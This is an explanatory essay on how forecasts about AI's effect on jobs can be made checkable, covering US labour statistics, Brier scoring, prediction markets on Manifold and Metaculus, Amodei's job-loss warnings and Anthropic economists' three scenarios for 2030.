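# Turning forecasts of transformative AI into checkable predictions about jobs

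## What makes a forecast about AI and jobs checkable?

Some heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and some forecasters expect "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, within a few years. Many economists expect firms to adopt AI slowly, and employment and wages to stay close to their past trends. US government statisticians survey the labour market every month, but even a few years of their data often can't show which group was nearer the truth, because the forecasters never committed to a number that the statistics could prove wrong.

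In July 2025 the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla warned that within five years AI would be able to perform 80% of any job. The warning appears in *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank ITIF whose author wants such forecasters to bet money on their claims. Khosla's claim would be hard to bet on because it is about what AI will be able to do, which employment figures don't measure. He could be right even if US employment were at a record high in July 2030, since firms might still pay people to do work that AI could do. He could also be right if unemployment were 15%. A year after Khosla's warning, Fortune (2026) reported a statement in which economists wrote that AI could bring large-scale job displacement. They were calling for better measurement and gave neither a date nor a size, so no jobs report could confirm or refute their claim.

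Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, said in a class published by Edge (2015) that prominent pundits seem to make bold predictions but leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. The guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions* recounts his test for a well-posed question, which is whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and give a definite answer. "Will AI transform work by 2030?" fails this test because even a clairvoyant who could see every office in 2030 would have to ask what counts as transforming.

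### The parts of a checkable forecast

Here is an invented example of a checkable forecast: "There is a 40% chance that the official employer survey for May 2030 will show fewer than 260,000 claims adjusters, examiners and investigators in the United States, down from 324,230 in May 2025. If AI stopped improving today, I would expect about 310,000." The May 2025 figure is real and comes from *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), the yearly release of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The forecast specifies the occupation, the data series, the date, the size of the change, the baseline (what to expect without the AI effect) and the probability.

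Specifying which workers a forecast covers is hard because official job categories differ from everyday usage. Two people could bet on "programmers" and have different workers in mind. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on user-written questions, *Will Automation by AI Cut Computer Programmer Jobs at least 25%* concerns the BLS category "computer programmers". One user objected that the country must have millions of programmers, not 140,000, then learned that BLS counts software developers, a much larger group, separately.

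A checkable forecast needs a data series that will be published, with the same method, until the forecast comes due. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a proposal for AI companies and donors to fund such betting, recommends large official statistics for this reason and warns against relying on data that a single company discloses voluntarily. Large statistics are also hard to manipulate. Someone with a few million dollars could distort a small firm's headcount but could hardly move the BLS count for a major occupation.

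A checkable forecast needs a date, because without one the forecaster can always say the change is still coming. It also needs to state the size of the change unambiguously. Another Manifold question, *In what year will AI take 25% of human jobs?*, can resolve if the labour force participation rate (the share of adults working or looking for work) "drops by 25% or more" from 62.5%. That could mean a fall of a quarter, to 46.9%, or a fall of 25 percentage points, to 37.5%.

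Without a baseline, a forecaster can get credit for a trend that was already under way. In *Employment Projections* (2022), BLS projected that cashiers would lose more jobs than any other occupation by 2031, largely because of self-checkout. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that AI would reduce the number of cashiers could therefore be right about the decline even if AI had no effect. A stated probability protects the forecaster, because "may" can mean anything from 2% to 90%, and readers will remember whichever meaning suits them.

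### From what AI can do to who has a job

A forecaster can be right that AI will be able to do a task but wrong that employment will fall as a result, because several steps lie between the two. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates exposure (how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up), adoption, the reassignment of tasks and the change in employment.

Exposure to AI does not always lead to adoption. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the standard economic model, in which firms give each task to whichever is cheaper, a worker or a machine. In that model, a capable system changes nothing if it costs more than the worker. Firms may also delay adopting a cheaper system while they retrain staff and rearrange their processes, as Manning points out in *Predicting AI's Impact on Work*. Adoption also depends on how many other tasks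 the worker still does. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. Automating it saves the firm the whole wage if it is the last task a person does in that job, but if nineteen others remain, the firm still needs the worker and has much less reason to spend the money.

Once firms hand tasks over to AI, the effect on employment depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose 1,000 workers each make one unit of something a week, and AI takes over tasks that fill 30% of their time, so a unit now needs 0.7 of a worker. For simplicity, assume that wages are the only cost, the AI costs almost nothing, and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so the price falls by 30%. If the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price, is *ε* at every price, sales rise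 to 1,000 × 0.7^(−*ε*) and the firms need 1,000 × 0.7^(1−*ε*) workers.

| Elasticity of demand | Units sold per week | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sales do not respond) | 1,000 | 700 |
| 0.5 | 1,195 | 837 |
| 1 | 1,429 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,707 | 1,195 |

The same automation cuts employment in the occupation by 30% in the first row and raises it by about 20% in the last. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derived the turning point at an elasticity of 1 for an industry where labour is the only cost. That assumption makes employment growth more likely. If wages made up only half the price, the same saving in labour would lower the price by 15%, and the elasticity would have to exceed about 2.2 before employment grew.

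Bessen's history of cotton shows both job growth and job loss in one industry. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but people bought a hundred times as much cloth, and employment grew. By the late twentieth century, people had most of the cloth they wanted. The broadwoven industry went from over 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs to technology and changing demand, and some to trade. An elasticity of demand measured today may therefore not hold in 2035.

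Bessen's model also assumes that machines make workers more productive without replacing them outright. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) drops that assumption and simulates a labour market in which AI "workers" apply for the same openings as people. AI did about a third of the work whatever the elasticity. Yet unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, where Bessen's formula would predict more jobs, and by only 0.7 and 0.3 points at elasticities of 4 and 8. These numbers are no guide to the size of any real effect, but the simulation does show how a forecast about layoffs alone could miss most of the job losses. At an elasticity of 1.5, people lost 21.6 jobs, 13.0 through reduced hiring and 8.6 through layoffs.

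Forecasts about jobs need to separate employment from pay, because the two can move in opposite directions. If AI takes over the easy parts of a job, fewer people may qualify for what remains, and EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains how wages can then rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the hard parts, more people can do the job, and employment may grow while pay drops. "AI will hurt paralegals" therefore needs to be restated as a forecast about either the number of paralegals or their wages.

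### What the public data count

For headcounts by occupation, forecasters mostly rely on two US surveys. The first is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) survey, which BLS uses to estimate employment and pay in about 830 occupations each year from employers' answers. According to BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages Technical Note*, the agency contacts a new batch of up to 189,000 workplaces every six months and pools six batches into each estimate. Pooling allows more detailed estimates but makes them less current. The May 2025 figures, published in May 2026, include answers from as far back as November 2022.

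OEWS leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, household workers and most of agriculture. So a freelance illustrator could lose every commission to image generators without changing the OEWS count.

That illustrator might show up in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. BLS's *Labor Force Statistics from the Current Population Survey* describes a sample of 60,000 eligible households, with questions on occupation, hours and earnings, that covers the self-employed and farm workers. The survey is quick and broad, but it reaches few people in any one occupation. About one OEWS job in 480 is held by a claims adjuster, examiner or investigator, so a month's CPS interviews would reach perhaps a hundred of them, and the monthly figure for that occupation would fluctuate by chance.

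Neither survey records much about what people do in their jobs. Both would still classify someone as a translator if they switched from translating to correcting machine output. Checking a forecast that AI will change most people's daily work but not their job titles requires another source of evidence.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose our forecaster gives the 40% chance above and a sceptic gives 5%. When BLS publishes the May 2030 figure in 2031, the usual way to compare them is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If employment fell below 260,000, the forecaster scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 and the sceptic (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90. If it did not, they score 0.16 and 0.0025. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared,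 confident mistakes add heavily to the score. Forecasters also have a reason to be honest, since a person who believes the chance is 40% gets the best expected score by stating 40%.

One outcome is weak evidence of who the better forecaster is, since an event with a 40% chance fails to happen more often than not. Scoring forecasters on many questions gives a better comparison. Suppose three of ten occupations fall below their employment thresholds. A forecaster who gave each occupation a 30% chance of doing so would have an average Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better, compared with 0.27 for one who gave each 5% and 0.57 for one who gave each 90%. However, the ten outcomes are not independent, because many occupations may shrink together if AI improves quickly and firms adopt it. A forecaster can therefore score very well or very badly because of one underlying guess.

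### Eleven occupations on Manifold

*How many of these jobs will have a 15% or more drop* is a prediction market and an early, fairly careful attempt to make a forecast about jobs checkable. Its creator picked eleven groups, among them lawyers, software developers, materials engineers, motor vehicle operators, retail sales workers and chief executives, and used BLS's 2031 employment projection for each. The market resolves to the fraction of groups that fail to reach 85% of the projected figure. If three of the eleven fell short, it would resolve to 27%. At one point the price was 34%, which suggests traders expected three or four groups to fall short.

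The title uses the word "drop", but the rule measures how far employment falls short of a projection. BLS had projected that the number of software developers would grow from 1.425 million in 2021 to 1.796 million in 2031. Eighty-five per cent of the 2031 figure is about 1.53 million, so the occupation could grow by 7% over the decade and still count as a "drop". I think most economists would defend this choice, since the effect of AI is the difference from what would have happened without it.

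That makes the outcome depend heavily on the projection, and employment has already passed this one. BLS started from 2021, when the pandemic still held employment down, and warned users about the low base. It projected 166.5 million jobs for 2031, but the total had already reached 170.3 million by 2025, according to newer BLS figures reported in FOX 10 Phoenix's *The 10 fastest-growing jobs in America over the next decade* (2026). For total employment to end up 15% below the old projection, it would now have to fall by about 17%. Traders who bet on a large AI effect may lose because of how employment recovered from the pandemic.

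The first argument over the rules was about recessions. BLS assumes full employment in the target year and does not try to predict business cycles, so a slump in 2031 would push many groups below the line. The creator's first draft removed from the list any job that missed its projection because of an identifiable outside shock, such as an economic crisis or a war. A reader objected that a recession hits nearly every occupation, so the rule could empty the list, and proposed adjusting for the change in overall employment instead. The creator then limited the rule to shocks that affect a single job, such as a ban on motor vehicles. For economy-wide shocks, the creator will adjust the criterion, perhaps by counting from projections made after the event.

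The reader's fix lowers every group's target by 5% if total employment comes in 5% under projection. This is better than the first draft because anyone can compute it, but its serious flaw is that it misses job losses spread evenly across occupations. If AI left employment 20% below projection in every occupation, every target would also fall by 20%, and no group would count as short. The adjusted forecast tests only which occupations AI hurts more than others, so anyone who expects AI to shrink employment across the board needs a second forecast about total employment.

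The rules also leave open which figures will decide the outcome in 2031, and the choice could change the result. BLS projections include the self-employed, but OEWS figures do not. For 2025 the two totals are 170.3 million and 155.5 million, a gap of about 9%, which would account for more than half of the 15% margin even if AI had no effect on jobs. The gap would probably be wider for farming, fishing and forestry, since OEWS excludes most farms.

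The market's full title includes the phrase "plausibly attributable to AI", but the rules contain no test for it. The creator excludes some other causes at their own discretion and counts whatever shortfall remains. The programmer market instead requires BLS or two credible third parties to attribute the fall to AI, so the outcome depends on who happens to write about it. Its creator also told users that the question will resolve as "not applicable" if BLS drops the category without a direct equivalent, so the bet would be void even if the category disappeared because AI had changed programming so much. The eleven-group market would normally count such a job as a drop, which is more sensible.

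The funding proposal for prediction markets takes a simpler approach by leaving cause out of the contract. Nobody can observe whether AI caused a number to fall, but anyone can check whether BLS reported a figure below a threshold. Estimating AI's effect then requires comparing that figure with a baseline for what would have happened without AI. BLS projections are an awkward baseline because they now allow for expected AI effects in some occupations. A forecaster who treats the newest projections as a world without AI would understate AI's effect.

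Conditional forecasts can show how much forecasters expect AI to affect employment. In Metaculus' *What will the percent change in the US employment levels be*, users of a forecasting site estimate future employment on the assumption that AI stops improving on standard tests. The difference between that estimate and their ordinary forecast is the effect they expect from further AI progress, recorded before the employment data arrive. The ordinary forecast can be scored against those data, but the conditional estimate can be scored only if AI progress does stall.

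## What do forecasts of transformative AI imply for particular jobs?

The best-known forecast of job losses from AI comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025, he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Unlike most such warnings, this one includes both a size and a deadline, but it has no probability, data series or definition of "entry-level white-collar". Anyone checking the forecast has to supply these, and different choices lead to very different numbers of lost jobs.

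### How Amodei's forecast changed

Both figures are the reporters' paraphrase. The only job figure in Amodei's own words describes an imagined future in which AI cures cancer, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Taken literally, 20% would be lower than today's share, since more than a third of American adults are already retired, studying or otherwise outside the labour force. The paraphrase is therefore the version worth testing.

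Amodei repeated the claim in a January 2026 essay, which Fortune (2026) summarised as 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs gone within one to five years. By May he was describing something milder. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he said at a briefing that once AI automates 90% of a job, people do the other 10%, which expands to fill their time while their output rises about tenfold. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who noticed that total coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. He also warned that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might strain the economy in unfamiliar ways. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss" but gave no figure or date.

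The May 2026 version implies nothing about employment without an estimate of the elasticity of demand. If AI took over 90% of the work of drafting contracts, lawyers would keep their jobs only if clients bought ten times as many contracts. Amodei gave no estimate, so either a boom or a collapse in legal employment would fit what he said. Of the two claims, only the one from May 2025 includes numbers.

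### Who is an entry-level white-collar worker?

Official statistics have no "white-collar" category. The broadest reasonable definition comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Anthropic economists Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), which counts twelve of the 22 major groups in the official occupational classification as "cognitive" work. Those twelve groups accounted for 62.4% of US employment in the 2025 CPS. They include nurses, schoolteachers and shop cashiers, though few people who worry about white-collar jobs have cashiers in mind.

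Axios lists technology, finance, law and consulting, along with "other white-collar professions". Four of the official groups match that list more closely: business and financial operations (which includes management consultants), computer and mathematical occupations, legal occupations, and office and administrative support. This narrower reading leaves out junior engineers and designers, though Amodei probably meant to include some of them.

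Neither the OEWS nor the CPS labels jobs as entry-level, so age has to stand in for it. The OEWS surveys employers and does not record workers' ages, so the data has to come from the CPS. Ages 22 to 27 cover roughly the first six years after a college degree. That range excludes a 45-year-old who retrains as a programmer but includes a 27-year-old who runs a team.

The number of jobs that "half" refers to depends on how many white-collar jobs are entry-level. The US labour force is about 170 million people, about 102 million of whom work in the twelve cognitive groups. The table below starts from the June 2026 unemployment rate of 4.2% and assumes that everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work and finds none.

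| Entry-level share of cognitive jobs | Entry-level jobs | Half of them | Resulting unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 million | 2.6 million | 5.7% |
| 10% | 10.2 million | 5.1 million | 7.2% |
| 20% | 20.4 million | 10.2 million | 10.2% |
| 53% | 54 million | 27 million | 20.1% |

If workers were spread evenly over a 45-year working life, a six-year age band would hold about 13% of them, and losing half of the white-collar jobs in that band would take unemployment to roughly 8%. On the narrower reading of "white-collar", the figure would be lower. Halving entry-level white-collar employment would therefore probably leave unemployment below the 10% to 20% that Amodei forecasts. For both parts of his forecast to come true, many older workers or people in other occupations would also have to lose their jobs, so the two parts need separate tests.

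Whether a forecast refers to gross or net job losses also matters. ITIF president Rob Atkinson argued that losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs over five years would equal only about six weeks of normal labour-market churn (ITIF, 2025). But churn is mostly people leaving jobs that someone else then fills. Amodei was talking about jobs that nobody fills, and a count of employed people measures that loss.

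### A restated forecast and the path it requires

Five years from the interview is the end of May 2030. Counting from the January 2026 essay would move the deadline to January 2031. The earlier date is fairer, because a forecaster who can reset the deadline by repeating the forecast can postpone it indefinitely. The one-year end of Amodei's range has already passed without a spike in unemployment.

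The number of people in their twenties will itself change by 2030, so it is better to measure the share of the age group with such jobs. Comparing the same months in both years removes seasonal swings. With those choices, the claim becomes two forecasts:

- There is a *p*% chance that, on average over March to May 2030, the share of Americans aged 22 to 27 who work in the four occupational groups will be at most half of its average for March to May 2025, according to the CPS.
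- There is a *q*% chance that the official unemployment rate will average at least 10% over March to May 2030.

Only Amodei can fill in *p* and *q*. For the reasons given in the previous section, neither forecast mentions AI, so each also needs a baseline. For the young workers, a natural baseline is the change over the same period among people of the same age in occupations that AI barely affects. A recession would hurt both groups, though not equally.

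About three and a half years remain from December 2026. If the share of young people in these occupations is still at its 2025 level, it has to fall by 18% a year to halve in time. If it has already dropped by a tenth, it has to fall by 15% to 16% a year.

Firms could halve their number of workers aged 22 to 27 without laying anyone off. In the sequence Axios describes, they first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace workers with AI. About a sixth of the age group turns 28 every year, so if every worker entered at 22 and stayed, a complete stop to hiring would halve the group in three years. To halve it by May 2030, firms would have to cut their hiring of young newcomers by about 86%, starting now and without a recovery. An early sign that Amodei was right would therefore be a collapse in hiring, possibly with layoffs at normal levels.

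The unemployment rate might not fully reflect that collapse, because it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. A graduate who finds no job and returns to university leaves the labour force. So the jobs forecast could come true even if the unemployment forecast failed.

Flat young white-collar employment until 2029 would not strictly refute either forecast, since Axios reported a common expectation that change would come gradually and then suddenly. But employment would then have to halve within about a year for the forecasts to come true.

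### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Korinek and colleagues set out three scenarios for the US economy, which they call modest, substantial and extreme change. They attach no probabilities and say the scenarios are not predictions. Their model turns assumptions about AI into figures for output, jobs and pay.

The model divides work into tasks, and each task into instances, such as reviewing one contract. In the substantial scenario, AI can handle 30% of the economy's tasks by the start of 2030, and people use it for 40% of the instances of those tasks. So AI does 12% of all work, compared with an estimated 1.4% in mid-2026. Each instance costs about 36% less with AI, a gain of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale the economists use. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.45, and then by labour's 60% share of income, gives a productivity gain of about 3%. Higher returns also attract investment,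 and GDP ends up 8.3% higher than it would be without AI.

The effect on jobs comes mainly from automation. AI does 12% of all work, three quarters of it alone, which takes 9% of all work away from people. People gain one new task for every four that AI automates, so the net loss is 6.75%. When AI only assists, workers need less time for each task, but the work also becomes cheaper and attracts more orders. On balance, this frees about another 0.7%. In the model, employment outside cognitive work must grow by roughly the sum of these two figures, or between 7% and 8%. Fewer people work outside cognitive jobs than in them, so the corresponding fall in cognitive employment is just under 5%. Firms and workers adjust with a delay, so cognitive employment is 3.9% below its mid-2026 level by January 2030.

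About nine tenths of that shift comes from automation net of new tasks. The economists chose the values for both automation and new tasks, so their assumptions largely determine the direction of change. By their approximate formula, cognitive employment would grow even in the modest scenario only if the elasticity of demand across tasks exceeded about 2.7. They set it at 0.5, and the estimates they cite range from below 1 to above 1. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the economists who read an early draft questioned whether exposed occupations would shrink at all.

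Unemployment then depends on how easily displaced workers move. From CPS records of job changes, Korinek and colleagues estimate that a cognitive worker's search for a job outside cognitive work is normally 17% as effective as a search inside it. They lower this to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, reasoning that a switch is harder when many people attempt it at once. These are the inputs and results for the start of 2030:

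| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
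| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Pay outside cognitive work rises because demand for builders and electricians grows as the economy gets richer, while their work gets no cheaper. Labour's share of income falls in all three scenarios.

The job figures depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts, which nobody knows. Korinek and colleagues assume that each year cognitive pay closes half of the gap to the level that would keep everyone in work. If pay adjusted immediately, cognitive employment in the extreme scenario would fall by only 1.3%, and overall unemployment would be 3.1%, below its normal level. But cognitive workers would earn 42% less than without AI. If the gap took about seven years to halve, cognitive employment would fall by 28.5%, unemployment would reach 15.2%, and cognitive pay would be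 slightly higher than without AI. Someone who checked only employment could therefore mistakenly conclude, in the first case, that AI had had very little effect.

Comparing the scenarios with official data requires a correction, because the model measures employment as a share of the labour force, which grows by 0.33% a year. By January 2030 the labour force would be about 1.2% larger than in mid-2026. So the often-quoted 21.5% fall in the extreme scenario means about 20.6% fewer people in cognitive jobs, and the 3.9% fall in the substantial scenario means about 2.8% fewer. In the modest scenario the number of cognitive workers rises by about 0.7%.

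The second correction concerns unemployment. The model's normal rate is 3.8%, but the official rate was 4.2% in June 2026. That is already higher than the modest scenario's figure for 2030, so it makes more sense to compare increases from the starting point, which are 0.1, 0.8 and 8.1 percentage points.

The scenarios could be checked against the share of the labour force in the twelve cognitive groups in the January 2030 CPS. That share was about 60% in 2025, and would be about 59.7% in the modest scenario, 57.7% in the substantial one and 47% in the extreme one. In the model, the share stays constant without AI. If it would in fact have risen, the measured share might barely change even if AI had the effect described in the substantial scenario.

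Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's 10–20% unemployment. In that scenario, AI's share of all work grows about twentyfold in three and a half years, and GDP is growing by 15.4% a year by the end. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas reject predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. Moll thinks such growth would require, among other things, automation to spread far faster than it ever has and AI to begin improving itself by automating research. When Amodei described the remaining 10% of a job expanding, he was recalling an argument made by Imas and other economists. Some of Anthropic's reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated changes already visible in the data.

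The model also leaves out recessions, financial crises, government responses and advances in robotics, any of which could change the official figures by 2030. It omits the further layoffs that would follow when unemployed people cut their spending, which would make the extreme scenario worse. It also does not account for displaced workers retiring or returning to college, which would hold unemployment down. The model does not distinguish workers by age, so it cannot be used to test the claim about entry-level jobs.

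Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults in August 2026 what they expected of AI's abilities, its use at work and the time a displaced worker needs to find a new job. They then ran the model on the answers of those who completed every question. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with cognitive employment down 4.2% and unemployment at 4.6%. The respondents did not forecast those outcomes themselves, so the result depends as much on the model as on public opinion.

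### AI 2027 and AI as a normal technology

Korinek and colleagues place their extreme scenario beside *AI 2027*, a story about the arrival of superhuman AI that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In the story, AI has started to take some jobs and create others by late 2026, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches. By July 2027 firms have nearly stopped hiring new programmers, while consultants who help businesses adopt AI are thriving. In one of the story's two endings, people lose their jobs as AI spreads through the economy in 2028, but few of them mind because AI systems inside the government manage the transition so well.

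The July 2027 claim is the most testable, but hiring is hard to observe for a single occupation. About 1% of American workers are software developers, so a month of CPS interviews reaches about five hundred of them, of whom only a handful would have started within the past month. The total number of developers is a better measure. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 0.63% of cognitive workers quit into unemployment each month. At that rate, an occupation that replaced none of them would shrink by about 7% in a year without any layoffs, and retirements and career changes would shrink it faster.

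So the claim could be restated as "The average number of software developers and programmers in the CPS will be at least 7% lower in 2028 than in the year to June 2027." This version also assumes that the hiring freeze lasts through 2028. If firms resumed hiring after a few months, the restated forecast could be wrong even if the story's claim about July 2027 was right.

The claim about late 2026 is now due for checking, but "turmoil" could mean falling employment, falling pay, or heavy turnover without either. Checking it requires a measure and a threshold, and anyone who picks them in December 2026 already knows much of the data.

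Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known opposing view in the same month, in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also expect people to spend more and more of their work directing and checking AI. They give no employment figures for 2027 or 2030. The closest available figures come from Anthropic's modest scenario, in which Korinek and colleagues say AI acts like a "normal technology". In that scenario, cognitive employment is almost unchanged and unemployment is 0.1 percentage points higher.

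Economists who expect an ordinary transition give somewhat larger numbers. Goldman Sachs expects unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjust, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. That rise would fall between the modest and substantial scenarios. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, estimated in late 2024 that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist about 5% of jobs over a decade. His figure combines jobs that would disappear with jobs that would get easier, so it can't be converted into a number of jobs lost.

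The opposing forecast with the nearest deadline comes from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics and a co-author of the scenarios. In July 2026 he wrote that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI". *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this remark with Amodei's warnings. As worded, the forecast could be right even if unemployment reached 7%, provided AI was not the cause.

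McCrory's own research suggests a stricter test. He compares the unemployment rate of workers whose tasks people often automate using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to that of less exposed workers. The forecast could then read: "Between July 2026 and July 2027, the unemployment rate of the more exposed workers will rise by no more than half a percentage point relative to that of the less exposed." The half point is an assumption, and McCrory might have chosen a different threshold.

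### Which claims could fail?

A forecast can be precise and still imply nothing about employment. *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)* (Ren and Khoja, 2025) gives dates, probabilities and resolution rules for dozens of claims. It gives a 65% chance that AI "drop-in remote workers", which can join a company and complete weeks of work alone, will exist by the end of 2027. It gives an 85% chance that AI will be able to do more than 99% of 2025's computer-aided design work by the end of 2030. Like Khosla's warning, both claims concern what AI can do, so both could come true while the number of drafters in the OEWS figures stayed the same.

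The table sorts the claims about jobs by how much a reader must add before public data could contradict them.

| Claim | What a reader must add |
|---|---|
| **Precise enough to fail** | |
| Unemployment of 10–20% by May 2030 (Amodei) | A probability in place of "could" |
| Cognitive employment and unemployment in January 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | A probability for each scenario |
| **Precise only with added assumptions** | |
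| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone by May 2030 (Amodei) | Occupations, ages, a baseline and a probability |
| Hiring of programmers nearly stopped by July 2027 (*AI 2027*) | A headcount threshold and how long the freeze lasts |
| No noticeable AI-driven rise in unemployment by July 2027 (McCrory) | A threshold and a comparison group |
| Economic change over decades (*AI as Normal Technology*) | A limit on job losses by a given year, with an allowance for recessions |
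| **Not testable as stated** | |
| The remaining 10% of a job expands to fill the day (Amodei) | A separate forecast of demand |
| A "decent possibility" of enduring job loss (Amodei) | A size, a date and a meaning for "enduring" |
| AI takes some jobs and creates others by late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Almost everything, since any year's data would fit |

Unlike a plain forecast, Korinek and colleagues' figures can be tested separately from how likely anyone thought the substantial scenario was. If by 2030 AI does 12% of all work, mostly unassisted, and cognitive employment has grown, their model is wrong. That test requires data on how much work AI does and how much of it AI does alone, which neither of the two big employment surveys collects.

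The missing probabilities matter most for Amodei, whose "could" might mean a 10% chance or a 60% chance. If unemployment is 5% in May 2030, a 10% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.01 on that question, which is excellent, while a 60% forecast would get 0.36, which is worse than a guess of 50%.

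## What do forecasters now expect for occupations by 2030 and 2035?

Two 2026 exercises attach dates, data and probabilities to the kind of claim Amodei made. The forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions for named occupations and will score them against official figures. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and fourteen co-authors surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts) and members of the public. In both exercises, the typical forecast for 2030 is a small decline in work, but forecasters give a large decline a substantial probability.

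### Ninety-three questions on Metaculus

Metaculus opened its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub in April 2026. The hub has 93 questions, counting each combination of outcome and year separately. Thirty-five are about how employment in fifteen occupational groups will have changed since 2025, and three are about the change in total employment. The rest cover wages, working hours, unemployment among new graduates, college degrees, productivity, labour's share of income and a few other outcomes.

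Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* lets anyone register and forecast. Five "Pro Forecasters" also take part. They are among the site's top scorers, have forecast on at least 75 scored questions and must explain their reasoning. Participants submit full probability distributions, so someone can consider a 10% fall most likely and still give growth a one-in-ten chance. Participants don't stake money, but Metaculus offers $30,000 in prizes for accuracy, $20,000 of which it won't award until 2036.

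Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight, so a minority that expects a collapse has little effect on the result. Suppose five people with equal weights expect changes of −30%, −10%, −5%, 0% and +5%. If the most pessimistic of them switched to −60%, the average would drop from −8% to −14%, but the median would stay at −5%.

Metaculus resolves the occupation questions using the OEWS, the yearly employer survey. If BLS redraws its occupational categories before 2035, Metaculus will convert the new figures back to the 2025 categories using a crosswalk, a table that links new codes to old ones. This is safer than the rule in the Manifold market on programmers, which voids the bet if the category disappears. But if BLS merged software developers with programmers, the answer would depend partly on how the crosswalk split the total.

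The choice of the OEWS also affects what counts as a lost job. Metaculus' *What will the percent change in people employed as software developers* lists a rise in self-employed developers among the reasons to expect a lower figure. Someone who leaves a company to build software alone with AI tools drops out of the OEWS, which lowers the figure just as a layoff would.

### The crowd's forecasts and the official projections

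The Hub's front page gives median forecast changes in total employment of +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. Its statistics page, with data from 5 December 2026, gives 0%, −0.9% and −2.2% for the same years. The table uses the figures from the statistics page. Forecasters see a 25% chance that the result will fall below the range in the fourth column and a 25% chance that it will fall above it.

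| Change since 2025 | Median, 2030 | Median, 2035 | Middle half of the 2035 forecast | Forecasters, 2035 | BLS ten-year projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employment | −0.9% | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | 61 | +3.5% (2025–35) |
| Software developers | −6.7% | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 | +10% (2025–35) |
| Labourers and movers | −1.8% | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% | 49 | +4.2% (2023–33) |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −0.5% | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% | 53 | +4.1% (2024–34) |
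| General managers | −3.2% | −4.6% | −18.0% to +8.0% | 54 | +5.8% (2023–33) |
| Schoolteachers | −0.9% | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% | 48 | −2.0% (2024–34) |
| Registered nurses | +7.7% | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 | about +6% (2025–35) |

The last column is only a rough guide, because some of its figures come from older projections and the categories do not always match. The BLS projection of 4.2% growth covers 3.0 million hand labourers, while the Metaculus group is more than twice as large. The figure for lawyers, from workxyz's *Lawyers*, leaves out law clerks, and the one for teachers, from workxyz's *Elementary School Teachers, Except Special Education*, covers only elementary schools. For nurses, Wagedex (2026) lists 19,470 added jobs a year, which is just under 6% over the decade if the base is about 3.4 million, the 2024 level in BLS's *Registered Nurses*.

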